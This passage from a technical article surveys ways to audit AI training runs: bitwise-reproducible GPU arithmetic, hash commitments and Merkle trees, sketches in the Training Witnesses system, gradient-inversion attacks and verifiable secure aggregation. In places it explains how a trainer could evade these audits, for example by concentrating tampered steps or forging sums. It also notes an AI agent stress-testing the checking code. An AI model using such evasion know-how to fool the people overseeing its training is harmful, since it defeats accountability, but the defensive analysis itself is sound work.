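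The device could compute all the machines' gradients first and pair them afterwards, but a full gradient of OPEN-1B takes up 6.4 GB in 32-bit numbers, or about 52 GB for eight machines. A procedure called TreeFold needs less memory. Whenever it holds two sums that cover the same number of machines, it adds them at once, with the lower-numbered machines on the left. For eight machines it goes like this:

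| Gradient that arrives | Additions | Sums held afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 |
| 2 | 1 + 2 | 1–2 |
| 3 | none | 1–2, 3 |
| 4 | 3 + 4, then (1–2) + (3–4) | 1–4 |
| 5 | none | 1–4, 5 |
| 6 | 5 + 6 | 1–4, 5–6 |
| 7 | none | 1–4, 5–6, 7 |
| 8 | 7 + 8, then (5–6) + (7–8), then (1–4) + (5–8) | 1–8 |

The additions follow the same pattern as carries in binary counting. The device holds at most four sums at once, which are the three on the list after gradient 7 and gradient 8 itself. It can move to disk any sums except the two it is adding.

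To replay a whole step, the device works through the 48 GPUs' computations one GPU at a time. For each GPU, it computes the gradients of the six micro-batches and averages them. It then adds up the gradients from each machine's eight GPUs in order, averages again and passes the result to TreeFold. In the main phase of the run, this takes 288 forward and backward passes. Judging by the speed that Donaghy and colleagues measured on one eight-GPU machine, a single H100 (the GPU used for the run) would need about 15 minutes per step and more than two years for the whole run. They therefore want many volunteers to check different steps against the published hashes.

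### The cost on the same hardware

Companies have their own reasons to want determinism, including easier debugging. If two runs should match bit for bit, an engineer can look for the first operation where they differ, which locates a fault far more precisely than comparing losses. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues propose this kind of comparison in *OpGuard* for finding faults in production training runs.

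Making the sum repeatable slows the backward pass of attention the most. In FlashAttention, a widely used implementation, the GPU computes gradients for blocks of "queries", one vector per token. Each of the GPU's multiprocessors (its larger processing units) computes one part of every block's gradient, and the GPU then adds the parts. The fast mode uses atomic addition. In the deterministic mode, the multiprocessors take turns adding their parts, which leaves some idle. Qiang and colleagues found that this lowers the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9%.

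They trace the waiting to a poor timetable. If all multiprocessors start with block 0, only one can add its part at a time, and the others queue. In their schedule for the simplest case, in which every token attends to every other, each multiprocessor starts with a different block:

| Time slot | Multiprocessor 0 | Multiprocessor 1 | Multiprocessor 2 | Multiprocessor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | block 0 | block 1 | block 2 | block 3 |
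| 2 | block 1 | block 2 | block 3 | block 0 |
| 3 | block 2 | block 3 | block 0 | block 1 |
| 4 | block 3 | block 0 | block 1 | block 2 |

No two multiprocessors need the same block at once, and each block receives its parts in the same order on every run. Block 0 receives them from multiprocessors 0, 3, 2 and 1, in that order. Other blocks have a different order, but determinism only requires each block's own order to stay the same.

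Language models usually let each token attend only to earlier tokens, so the tasks differ in length. The schedule for this case gives each multiprocessor a long task and a short one. Let n be the number of multiprocessors, c the time to compute one part and r the time to add it. In a simplified model, the old schedule takes about n(c + r) for each attention head (one of several attention calculations run in parallel), and the new one takes (n + 1)(c + r)/2, or little more than half as long. The measured gain was smaller, at most 1.28 times the old speed, and Qiang and colleagues caution that their model leaves out much of a real GPU's behavior. If the largest loss and the largest gain came from the same setting, deterministic attention would still run its backward pass at about 79% of the nondeterministic speed.

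The slowdown is much smaller for a complete training step. If attention's backward pass takes a tenth of the step, a 37.9% drop in its throughput makes the step about 6% longer. According to Qiang and colleagues, the other operations slow down only a little because large batches keep a GPU busy without splitting individual sums. Rhyner and colleagues cite a 2% overhead for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training software.

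DeepSeek also describes the overhead of its deterministic training software as minimal, though achieving this took considerable engineering. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard matrix multiplication library, with its own library. It also dropped split-K, which divides one long sum among several processing units, wherever it could.

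The figures from Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, look much worse, but they are for inference, the use of a finished model. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, puts the overhead of the company's deterministic operations at about 61.5% and says that another team, SGLang, later cut it to about 34%. Rhyner and colleagues give a range of 1.6 to 2.1 times the normal running time for the same operations. An inference service handles batches of constantly changing size, and these operations have to return the same bits for a request whatever else is in the batch. Replaying a training step uses the original batch sizes and doesn't need that guarantee, so the inference figures probably overstate how much an auditor's requirements would slow training.

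### The cost across different hardware

Bitwise reproducibility is far more expensive, at least in the way OPEN-1B achieves it. Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with a well-optimized PyTorch version of the same model, with hashing switched off in both. Utilisation here is the share of each GPU's theoretical peak speed that goes into useful work:

| | One machine: tokens per second | Utilisation | Six machines: tokens per second | Utilisation |
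|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, BF16 | 288,000 | 40.5% | 1,136,000 | 26.6% |
| RepOps, BF16 | 23,600 | 3.3% | 129,100 | 3.0% |
| RepOps, int8 (used for the run) | 42,100 | 5.9% | 217,500 | 5.1% |

Training with RepOps was 6.8 times slower than with PyTorch on one machine and 5.2 times slower on six. These ratios somewhat understate the slowdown because they compare RepOps's faster 8-bit integer version (int8) with a 16-bit version of PyTorch. When both used BF16, RepOps was about 12 times slower on one machine and 9 times slower on six. The gap narrowed with more machines mainly because the cluster's slow network slowed PyTorch, so it would probably stay wider on a faster network.

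Only a little of the slowdown comes from summing gradients between machines. On six machines, the deterministic all-reduce took about two seconds longer than NCCL's. A whole step took about 22 seconds with RepOps and about 4 seconds with the PyTorch version, so most of the slowdown must arise inside the GPUs.

The hardware is part of the difficulty. Rhyner and colleagues point out that the special circuits GPUs use for matrix multiplication round intermediate results differently from one vendor to another, so two chips can add the same numbers in the same order and get different totals. Integers avoid this because adding them involves no rounding, as long as the total fits in the available bits. In OPEN-1B, the largest matrix multiplications use 8-bit integers with 32-bit totals. For the query gradients that cause so much waiting in FlashAttention, the software converts the parts to 64-bit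 fixed-point numbers, which the GPU can add like integers, in any order, with the same result.

CertiSum extends the idea of exact sums to floating point. In the three-digit example, a computer that kept a fourth digit until the end would get 1008 in any order and round once, to 1010. CertiSum works with MXFP4, a format in which blocks of 32 four-bit numbers each share a scale factor. The products of such numbers are whole multiples of a common unit, and GPUs usually add them in 32-bit floating point, which holds 24 significant bits. If the absolute values of all the products in a sum add up to less than 2²⁴ units, no partial sum needs rounding in any order. CertiSum calculates a quick-to-compute upper bound on that total. If the bound is low enough, it accepts the GPU's normal result. Otherwise, it recomputes the sum exactly in a wider format.

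In a test run, 99.2% of the matrix-multiplication results needed no more than 24 bits. But CertiSum skips the quick check and uses the exact method for attention and most of the multiplications that produce weight gradients, because the check rarely succeeds there. With the larger input sizes tested, training steps took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than with ordinary MXFP4, a small slowdown compared with OPEN-1B's.

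The resulting weights and optimizer values matched bit for bit over 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. They also matched when Rhyner and colleagues changed every 40 steps the number of AMD GPUs and how the model and data were split among them. The tests used at most four GPUs. The comparison between vendors included no sum across GPUs, so it did not test a gradient all-reduce on both vendors' hardware. CertiSum also does not let an auditor use a laptop, since the tests covered only recent data-centre GPUs with built-in support for MXFP4.

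### Is OPEN-1B "fully auditable"?

Donaghy and colleagues call OPEN-1B fully auditable, meaning that anyone can verify every operation on every piece of training data. The design supports much of this claim, but there are several reasons for caution.

The most serious problem is that RepOps is proprietary. An auditor who replays a step with it relies on the trainer's own software for the arithmetic. If a routine in the library altered the gradients for certain inputs, the replay would repeat the alteration, just as it would have repeated the faulty zeros in the earlier attempt at OPEN-1B. An independent version of RepOps would solve this, but no one has written one, and its programmers would have to know the exact order of additions in every routine.

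All nine authors work for Gensyn, which owns the library and stands to profit if demand for verifiable training grows. This makes independent tests more important, especially as the published evidence does not fully support the claim. The run was interrupted several times, and the team checked each restart by comparing hashes for the repeated steps. That is good evidence of determinism on one cluster, but it doesn't test different hardware. Donaghy and colleagues also state that the result does not depend on the number of devices, but Rhyner and colleagues note that Donaghy's team reports no replay on a different number. However, Gensyn has published what outsiders need to check for a mismatch, which suggests that it doesn't expect them to find one.

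The use of int8 also limits what the run demonstrates. Large runs generally train in floating point, where the order of additions matters in every matrix multiplication, and RepOps has had only short speed tests in BF16. The team chose int8 because reproducible BF16 would have been about 1.6 times slower. This choice made the model worse. By the end of training, its loss and that of a BF16 version trained in PyTorch on the same data had drifted about 0.2 apart, against a final loss of about 2.6. Low-precision training often relies on stochastic rounding, which rounds numbers up or down at random so that the errors cancel out on average. A reproducible run can use it only if every device draws the same random numbers, and OPEN-1B avoided it.

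Finally, the model is small enough to fit on one device, which makes the replay described above possible, and the run used no tensor, pipeline or expert parallelism. Its average score on a standard set of ten tests was 50.1, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. OLMo 2 1B trained on ten times as much data, so the gap is little evidence about the effect of reproducible arithmetic itself. But the slow software was one reason Gensyn stopped at 400 billion tokens, and a company competing on quality would be reluctant to accept the same limit.

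## Committing to gradients and training states

Repeatable arithmetic lets an auditor recompute worker 5's gradient to the last bit, but the auditor also needs the original gradient for comparison. A trainer that hands over the original only when asked can first work out which answer would pass. The trainer therefore has to fix its claims during the run, before it knows what the auditor will check, usually with commitments.

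*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes two properties that a commitment should have. It should be hiding, meaning that nobody can learn anything about the value from it until the person who made it opens it (reveals the original value), and binding, meaning that this person cannot open it to a different value.

A plain hash is binding, but it hides only what outsiders can't guess. Suppose worker 5 publishes the hash of its batch number and the run has a million batches. Anyone can hash all million numbers and find the match almost at once. A gradient is harder to guess, but someone who has the weights and suspects a particular batch can compute that batch's gradient and compare hashes. The remedy is a salt, a random number that the worker adds before hashing and keeps secret until it opens the commitment:

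c = H(entry ‖ salt)

where H is the hash function. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, use a 256-bit salt in a design for auditing companies that fine-tune models (train existing ones further) for customers. The salts in their prototype are public, so its commitments bind without hiding.

### Building the record

A record for eight workers starts with one hash per worker. Worker r at step t hashes its batch, its gradient and a salt together with t and r. Without r in the hash, worker 6 could copy worker 5's hash and claim the same work as its own. *OVIG* likewise hashes each item's position along with the item.

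The trainer then joins the eight hashes in a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. The arithmetic is easier to follow with a toy hash that turns two numbers a and b into the last two digits of 3a + 7b. (It would be useless in practice, because anyone can find other inputs with the same result.)

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
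| Workers 1 to 8 | 12, 45, 83, 20, 67, 31, 58, 94 |
| Workers 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 51, 89, 18, 32 |
| Workers 1–4, 5–8 | 76, 78 |
| Root | 74 |

To prove that worker 5's entry is in the tree, the trainer gives the auditor the entry and three other hashes: 31 for worker 6, 32 for workers 7–8 and 76 for workers 1–4. The auditor hashes the entry, gets 67, and works upwards:

- 67 and 31 give 18
- 18 and 32 give 78
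- 76 and 78 give 74

The result matches the root. If the trainer had altered the entry so that its hash came to 68, the same steps would give 21, 87 and 37.

With SHA-256, the proof's three hashes take up 96 bytes. The proof grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries, so for 1,000 workers it needs 10 hashes, or 320 bytes. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) uses a tree for this reason to protect the labels and files of an audio dataset. The proof also does not reveal the other workers' entries, which matters if the eight workers are organisations that distrust each other.

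Next, the trainer chains the steps together:

h_t = H(h_{t−1} ‖ t ‖ root_t ‖ state_t)

where state_t is a hash of the training state after the step. The chain fixes the order of the steps and exposes a missing one. But to prove that step 400 belongs to a chain of 100,000 steps, the trainer would have to hand over every later link. Xia and colleagues therefore close the run with both the last link of the chain and the root of a second Merkle tree, built over all the steps. For 100,000 steps, the second tree adds 17 hashes, so the full proof for worker 5 at one step takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

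Each worker signs its own entry, and the trainer signs each link. Liu and Sharma use every signing key only once. Their program derives the next private key by hashing the current one, puts the matching public key in the record, and retires the old key. Someone who steals the current key can sign false records from then on but cannot forge earlier ones.

Signatures don't stop a trainer that holds all the keys from rebuilding the record and signing it again. To prevent this, someone outside the trainer's control has to hold a copy of the root. *Poisoned Acoustics* suggests using git (a system for tracking versions of files), a blockchain or Certificate Transparency (public logs of website certificates). Git offers weaker protection on its own because the owner of a repository can rewrite its history, so it helps only if outsiders keep copies.

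Submitting a root every hour, rather than once at the end of a three-month run, cuts the time a trainer has to fabricate a consistent record from three months to an hour. The auditor must also accept only one root for each period, or the trainer could prepare several records and reveal whichever suits it. Once the root is submitted, the auditor can randomly select steps to check.

### What an entry has to fix

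The record only constrains what it covers. Each missing item gives the trainer a different way out:

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights before the step | A worker computes on old weights, or the trainer slips in an extra update between two steps |
| Batch | Worker 5 waits for the audit and then names whichever batch fits its gradient |
| Random state | The trainer blames a mismatch on different random numbers |
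| Each contribution | The auditor cannot tell which worker's gradient was wrong |
| Sum | The auditor cannot tell a wrong gradient from a faulty reduction |
| Optimizer values before and after | The trainer alters the running averages between steps |
| Weights after the step | Nothing connects the step to the next one, or the run to the released model |

The optimizer values are the easiest to overlook. Suppose Adam's running average of gradients is 0.40 for some weight, and the trainer changes it to 0.20 between two steps. The weights stay the same, so their hashes still match. If the gradient at the next step is 0.40, the average becomes 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.22 instead of 0.40, and the weight moves only about half as far as it should. If the record includes the optimizer values, the auditor can see that they differ between the end of one step and the start of the next.

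The training state also includes the position in the data. Donaghy and colleagues save the number of documents used from each source, the state of the random number generator that picks the next source, and the tokens left over from the last document. Without the leftover tokens, every later window of text would start in the wrong place.

Xia and colleagues used a small two-layer model to test what happens when parts of the record are missing. Without a fingerprint of the agreed settings and starting model, the company could swap in a different starting model unnoticed. Without the batch field, it could train on data it had never committed to. Without a hash of the checkpoint, it could forge the last checkpoint.

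These fields add little to the record's length. The state after one step is also the state before the next, so the chain needs to store it only once. Each worker's entry contains its batch and contribution, and the step's entry contains the sum.

### Hashing gradients or only states

Many designs do not record gradient contributions. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* describes a ledger that contains no gradients, and the records in Xia et al. and in Liu and Sharma only link each training state to the next. This omission matters little when a single GPU does all the work, because there is no need to identify which worker caused an error.

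With eight workers, as in the test case, a replay without hashes of the individual contributions can show that the step went wrong but not which worker was responsible. Those hashes would identify worker 5.

Hashing the contributions also lets the auditor check a step with less computation. The auditor can test worker 5 alone by recomputing one gradient instead of eight. In a run with 1,000 workers, testing one worker takes a thousandth of the work of replaying the step. For a regulator auditing a single company, this reduction may matter more than knowing which processor was at fault.

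*Trusting What You Cannot See* describes AFTUNE, a system that divides the model into blocks of layers and hashes the values and gradients that pass between them. An auditor can then replay one block over a few training steps without the rest of the model. A mismatch narrows the problem to that block and those steps, but doesn't identify the worker responsible.

Changing the last bit changes the whole hash, so an auditor whose hardware rounds differently can't tell harmless rounding from a swapped batch. The auditor then needs either the original numbers, which take up an enormous amount of data, or a sketch, which is a much shorter summary that changes only slightly when the numbers change slightly.

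### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a system that uses sketches to record every step of a training run. During training, a program on the trainer's own machines replays a random 1% of the steps. An auditor later checks the hashes and signatures in the finished record and confirms that the released model matches the record. This check takes little compute because the auditor repeats no training, but its value depends on the program that did the replays.

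#### Fingerprints of the weights

The sketch multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix Q, which has far fewer columns than rows. For example, if a row of four weights is (0.5, 0.2, −0.1, 0.4) and Q has the single column (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the result is half the sum of the weights, or 0.5. If the trainer raises the first weight by 0.1, the result becomes 0.55, so the change is detectable. But if the trainer also lowers the second weight by 0.1, the result stays at 0.5 and the sketch misses both changes.

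Liu and Sharma prove that if Q has l randomly chosen columns, any change to a row that leaves its sketch the same must alter at least l + 1 weights. In the example, l is 1, so the trainer had to alter two weights. Each replay also compares one random weight exactly, because this check is more likely to catch a change that alters more weights.

The program then hashes the projections (the results of these multiplications), which brings back some of the rounding problem, because an auditor whose hardware gives slightly different projections will get a different hash. In their experiments, Liu and Sharma compared the unhashed projections and counted relative differences above about one part in 100,000. Their proofs assume exact arithmetic, so it is unclear how well the hashed version would work on other hardware.

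Optimizer values don't need a sketch, because nobody has to recompute them from the released model. The program hashes them in several rounds, using secret random multipliers. Each round has at most a 50% chance of missing a change, so 20 rounds would all miss it less than once in 900,000 attempts.

#### Which data went in

The record holds an ordinary hash of each batch, plus a short "rolling" hash of every run of L consecutive tokens in it. Suppose L is 3, the tokens are 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, and the rolling hash treats each run as a three-digit number and keeps the remainder after division by 97:

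| Run | Number | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4 | 314 | 23 |
| 1, 4, 1 | 141 | 44 |
| 4, 1, 5 | 415 | 27 |

The program gets each number from the previous one by dropping the first digit and appending a new one, so even a long text takes little time to process. The real system divides by a very large prime, which makes accidental matches rare.

An auditor who wants to know whether a test question was in the training data hashes its runs and looks them up in the record. If they are there, the question was probably in a declared batch (an inclusion query), and if none are, it was not (an exclusion query). The system's public website stores the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact table that sometimes reports an item that was never added but never misses one that was. The filter therefore suits exclusion queries, where a missed item would do the most harm.

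The method finds only exact text, so if a trainer reworded the test questions, their hashes would no longer match. The answers also apply only to the declared data. If worker 5's undeclared batch contained the test questions, an exclusion query would wrongly show that the run had not used them, unless the program happened to replay that step.

Hiding data inside the training program would also circumvent the queries. Liu and Sharma therefore save the compiled program for one update, measure its size and record its hash. A program containing a whole dataset would be suspiciously large.

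#### How likely is a cheat to be caught?

The main theorem limits the chance that the auditor accepts a record with at least k false updates. A single false update that leaves the optimizer values correct escapes with a probability of at most

1 − p · G/W

apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography. Here p is the share of updates that the program replays, W is the number of weights, and G is the smallest number of altered weights that could leave the sketch unchanged. For k false updates, the theorem raises the worst-case value for one update to the power k.

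For large models, this guarantee is very weak. With l = 20, a trainer could in principle hide a change to 21 weights. If the model has 2.02 billion weights and 1% of updates are replayed, the bound guarantees only a 0.01 × 21/2,020,000,000 chance of detection, or about one in ten billion. Such a small change may do no harm, and in tests on a model with 100 million weights, the changes that the sketch missed barely affected the output. Liu and Sharma also tried to train a model to behave differently on chosen text while keeping its sketch the same, and the sketch exposed every attempt they report. These results are encouraging, but they come from experiments on a small model.

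A swapped batch is much easier to detect because it changes nearly all the weights, and any replay of that step would expose it. With 1% of steps replayed, the chance of catching k such steps is

1 − 0.99^k

The chance of detection is 63% for 100 false steps and 95% for 300, but only 1% for a single one. Worker 5's one false batch would therefore go undetected 99 times out of 100.

Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any amount of tampering that earlier research found effective for poisoning a model. However, they spread the tampered sequences evenly over the run. A trainer that knows about the random checks would put the tampered sequences in as few steps as possible, making the checks much less likely to include those steps.

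#### The cost and the trusted program

For a model with 2.02 billion weights, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory. Most of the extra time was spent copying optimizer values to the host computer and waiting for the program to write the record. The tests used two GPUs that spent much of their time communicating, so the system could do some of its copying while they waited. Liu and Sharma give no measurements for the hundreds or thousands of GPUs in a large run.

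A more serious problem is that these figures and the proofs apply to different versions of the system. The proofs assume a cryptographic method for showing that the checking program ran correctly. That would be slow, so the version Liu and Sharma timed instead uses the scrambled program mentioned in the first section, with the signing keys hidden inside it. This program runs on the trainer's machines. A trainer that extracted the keys could sign any record, including false replays, and the auditor could not detect it.

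The checking code also shares a Python process with the trainer's own code. To detect tampering, the system copies and hashes the functions it relies on, checks them again at each call and rejects certain risky instructions. Liu and Sharma describe this as a best-effort defence. They gave the software to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, which worked for eight hours without producing a false record that passed. They have not had a professional security audit.

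That test provides little evidence about a company with months to spend and a billion-dollar model at stake. The system seems better suited to its stated purpose of checking researchers' claims on a public leaderboard, where cheating would bring less reward and sceptical readers could repeat a suspicious run. If the auditor distrusts the company, the program would probably have to run in an enclave, and the auditor would have to trust the enclave's hardware.

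### What it costs to hash everything

OPEN-1B used no sketches, and hashing its full training state added about 6 seconds to every step. As Donaghy and colleagues added machines, this fixed cost took up a growing share of the time:

| Machines | Step without hashing (from measured speeds) | Hashing's share of the full step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 s | 4.9% |
| 2 | 57 s | 9.3% |
| 4 | 30 s | 16.7% |
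| 6 | 22 s | 21.4% |

The hashing time is fixed because each machine holds a complete training state, divided among its eight GPUs. The machines hash their copies in parallel, so each GPU hashes an eighth of the state however many machines there are, while its share of the batch shrinks as more machines join. If the trainer divided a single copy among all 48 GPUs, each would hash only a sixth as much.

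The same hash would take a much larger share of the time on faster software. The PyTorch version of the model needed only about 4 seconds per step on six machines, so 6 seconds of hashing would take up more than half of the total time.

The host's processor probably spends most of the 6 seconds computing the hash, which a GPU could do faster by working on many pieces at once. Donaghy and colleagues blame the copying of data to the host. But at four bytes per value, each GPU's share of the weights, gradients and two optimizer averages is about 3.2 GB, which would take only 0.13 seconds to copy even at 25 GB per second.

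AFTUNE already uses the GPU for hashing. It cuts each array of numbers into chunks, hashes them in parallel, and then hashes the list of results on the host. The full system made fine-tuning a model with 14 billion weights 11% to 28% slower, according to *Trusting What You Cannot See*. Hashing typically accounted for most of the delay, because it occupies the GPU and training has to wait. AFTUNE also hashes the values that pass between its blocks at every step, so hashing OPEN-1B's state should take less time. Still, the result suggests that moving the work to the GPU would not eliminate the delay.

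The option with the least overhead is to hash less. Xia and colleagues use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Hashing that state added at most 0.74% to the time per step, while deterministic arithmetic added between 13% and 77%. A trainer of a full-sized model could instead hash the state only every tenth step, but an auditor might then have to replay ten steps to check one.

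### A true record of a false claim

In the test case, worker 5 commits to the −0.4 that it sends, but falsely names the declared batch as its source. The auditor later finds a valid signature, a correct path from the entry to the root, and eight committed contributions that average 0.30, matching the record. These checks pass because the commitment prevents worker 5 from changing its claim later but doesn't verify that the −0.4 came from the declared batch.

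The commitment does prevent worker 5 from producing another gradient or naming another batch if the auditor recomputes the gradient and gets 0.4. Worker 5 could still refuse to open the commitment, so the auditor has to count a refusal as a failure, as Xia and colleagues do.

Worker 5 could also do the opposite and commit to the correct 0.4 while sending −0.4. Its entry would match a replay, but the committed contributions would average 0.40, not the recorded 0.30. With ordinary hashes, the auditor needs all eight gradients to detect this mismatch. Additive commitments remove that need because the auditor can combine them to check the sum without seeing the gradients.

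## Proving a sum without revealing its parts

With an additive (or additively homomorphic) commitment, anyone can combine the commitments to two numbers into a commitment to their sum. An ordinary hash doesn't allow this because it scrambles its input, so the hashes of 3 and 4 have no useful relation to the hash of 7.

### Commitments that add up

The simplest version raises a fixed base to the power of the committed value. *PRoVeFL* (2026) uses it for public checks in federated learning, a form of training in which workers keep their data to themselves and send their updates to a central server, which adds them. Take base 2 and arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Contributions of 3 and 4 give

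2³ = 8,  2⁴ = 16,  8 × 16 = 128 ≡ 13,  2⁷ = 128 ≡ 13

The workers publish the commitments 8 and 16. If the server announces a sum of 7, the auditor multiplies the commitments, raises 2 to the power of 7, and gets 13 modulo 23 both times. If the server announces 6, the second calculation gives 18, and the auditor knows that something is wrong.

Anyone can find the exponent behind a commitment modulo 23 by trying them all. The powers of 2 also repeat after eleven steps, so 3 and 14 have the same commitment. Real systems use groups with around 2²⁵⁶ elements, where ordinary sums are too small to reach the point where powers repeat and nobody knows a practical way to recover a random exponent.

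A gradient has many entries, so each gets its own base:

c = g₁^x₁ · g₂^x₂ · … · g_d^x_d

A method often called homomorphic hashing turns the whole gradient into one short value. Multiplying the hashes of two gradients gives the hash of their entry-by-entry sum.

Like a plain hash, this one hides only what outsiders can't guess, and mixing in a salt before hashing would destroy the additive property. A Pedersen commitment instead puts a random number r in an exponent of its own, over another base h. For a single value,

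c = g^x · h^r

With g = 2 and h = 3, the first worker might choose r = 5 and publish 8 × 3⁵ ≡ 12, and the second might choose r = 2 and publish 16 × 3² ≡ 6. The product is 72 ≡ 3. The auditor needs only the sum of the contributions, 7, and the sum of the random numbers, also 7, to check that 2⁷ × 3⁷ ≡ 3.

The commitment 12 reveals nothing about the contribution 3, because a contribution of 4 with r = 9 would also produce 12, as would any other contribution with a suitable r. But a worker who can calculate these alternatives can open its commitment to any value. Calculating them is easy here because 3 ≡ 2⁸. Real systems choose g and h so that nobody knows the exponent that links them.

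If worker 5 commits to the correct 0.4 but sends −0.4, the product of these eight commitments is a commitment to 32 (in tenths), while the published sum is 24. The auditor can detect the mismatch without seeing any gradient, but cannot tell which worker caused it. In the imaginary run with 1,000 workers, the auditor would need 1,000 short values and the published sum for each step instead of 2 PB of gradients.

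### What a gradient reveals about its batch

If one company owns all the workers, the saving in data may be reason enough to use such commitments. Eight organisations with private data have a stronger reason, because a gradient can reveal the training examples used to compute it. *DAGER* (2024) reports almost perfect recovery of text from language-model gradients, for batches of up to 128 sequences. The main condition is that the whole batch has fewer tokens than the model's hidden dimension. This is the length of the vector that represents each token inside the model, typically a few thousand.

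Adding noise to gradients is a common defence, and it defeats DAGER. But under moderate noise, *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) still scored above 70% on a measure of word overlap with the original text. It also reached about 60% for batches of 16 sequences on encoder models, in which every token can attend to the whole text. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) reports better reconstructions than earlier methods for long texts in batches of 16.

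Larger batches generally make reconstruction harder. *ARES* (2026) reports that one class of attack is usually limited to batches of fewer than 64 examples, but it also presents an attack on larger batches in which the server plays an active role. *CENSOR* (2025) reports that most of the threat occurs in the first few passes through the data, though its tests used batches of one, which are the easiest to attack. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) finds a gap between controlled demonstrations and the risk in realistic deployments, but it covers only vision models.

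Each GPU in the OPEN-1B run averaged gradients over 24 sequences, or about 98,000 tokens, before it exchanged anything, which is far outside DAGER's condition. The danger is therefore greatest when organisations fine-tune a shared model on small batches, such as a few patient records at a time. None of these studies shows that large batches are safe, and the attacks keep improving.

### Secure aggregation

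Commitments hide the contributions from the auditor, but the workers still have to add them up somewhere. Secure aggregation lets a server compute the sum without seeing the individual contributions. Each pair of workers agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Suppose three workers hold 3, 4 and 5, and their masks are 10 for workers 1 and 2, 6 for workers 1 and 3, and 2 for workers 2 and 3:

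| Worker | Contribution | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +10 +6 | 19 |
| 2 | 4 | −10 +2 | −4 |
| 3 | 5 | −6 −2 | −3 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

In practice the numbers wrap around at a large modulus, so each masked value looks random. If a worker drops out, its masks no longer cancel. Workers therefore distribute shares of their secrets beforehand, so that enough of the remaining workers can together reconstruct the missing masks. Each worker also adds a mask of its own, which protects its value if its message arrives after the others have reconstructed its shared masks.

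Hiding the individual contributions makes it easier to falsify their sum, because no worker has the others' contributions to check it against. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) notes that the basic protocol does not guarantee that the server behaves consistently. The server might skip part of the sum to save computation, or add a backdoor.

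### Checking the server

*VerifyNet* aims to both hide the gradients and prove the server's result. It uses a homomorphic hash, which *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (2022) describes as computationally demanding because every entry of the vector requires a slow operation called a bilinear pairing. *VeriFL* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reduces the extra traffic to an amount that doesn't depend on the vector's length. It can also check several rounds together, which reduces the number of hash calculations, according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of the field. When rounds are checked together, the workers learn of a false sum only at the end of the group.

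Newer schemes replace most of this cryptography with an inner product. The workers agree on a random vector, multiply it entry by entry with their gradients, and add up the results. With the four gradients from the ring example and the random vector (2, 7, 1, 5):

| Worker | Gradient | Inner product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 4, 2) | 27 |
| 2 | (2, 5, 1, 3) | 55 |
| 3 | (1, 2, 6, 4) | 42 |
| 4 | (4, 3, 2, 7) | 66 |
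| Total | (10, 11, 13, 16) | 190 |

The inner product of the true total with the random vector is also 190. A server that changed the 11 to 12 would get 197. But a server that knew the random vector in advance could announce the false total (17, 9, 13, 16), which also gives 190.

Earlier schemes kept the vector secret from the server, so a single leak would break them. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) instead derives the vector from a hash of the server's own result. Changing the result also changes the vector, so the server can't choose a result to fit a known vector.

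According to the proof, a forger would have to search the whole space of possible vectors, which seems too optimistic. The server can privately try one false result after another until the inner products match. The number of attempts needed depends on how many values the inner product can have, and a longer gradient doesn't increase it. With 32-bit values, around four billion attempts would be enough, so the scheme needs an inner product with many more possible values.

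Zhou (2026), in *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*, keeps the vector secret but divides the work between two servers. Each worker splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the original and sends one to each server. The inner products serve as tags, and a forged result has less than a one in 2⁶⁰ chance of passing. This depends on the two servers not colluding.

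The table shows the time each worker spends making and checking the proof. EIFL's times also include checking the other workers' signatures. The last two rows are older schemes from Zhou's comparison, and OPSA's developers measured its figures on their own hardware.

| Scheme | Workers | Vector length | Time per worker | Proof or tag data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFL | 100 | 20,000 | 0.09 s | 7.8 KB |
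| EIFL | 100 | 100,000 | 0.17 s | 7.8 KB |
| Zhou | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.02 s | 8 bytes |
| Zhou | 1,000 | 80,000 | 0.07 s | 8 bytes |
| OPSA (uses an enclave) | 1,000 | 80,000 | 0.26 s | 152 bytes |
| RVFL | 1,000 | 80,000 | 210 s | 640 KB |

In Liao and colleagues' largest test, masking took about 8.3 of the 8.8 seconds that each worker spent on a round. OPEN-1B's gradient is 16,000 times as long as the one in that test. At the same speed, masking would take about 37 hours per step, and either of the new checks would take about 25 minutes. A serious implementation would be much faster, because these prototypes are single-threaded and GPUs are good at this kind of arithmetic, but the tests are still far from the scale of large training runs.

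Several of these schemes have also turned out to be flawed. Zhou notes that researchers have found problems in VerSA and broken VOSA.

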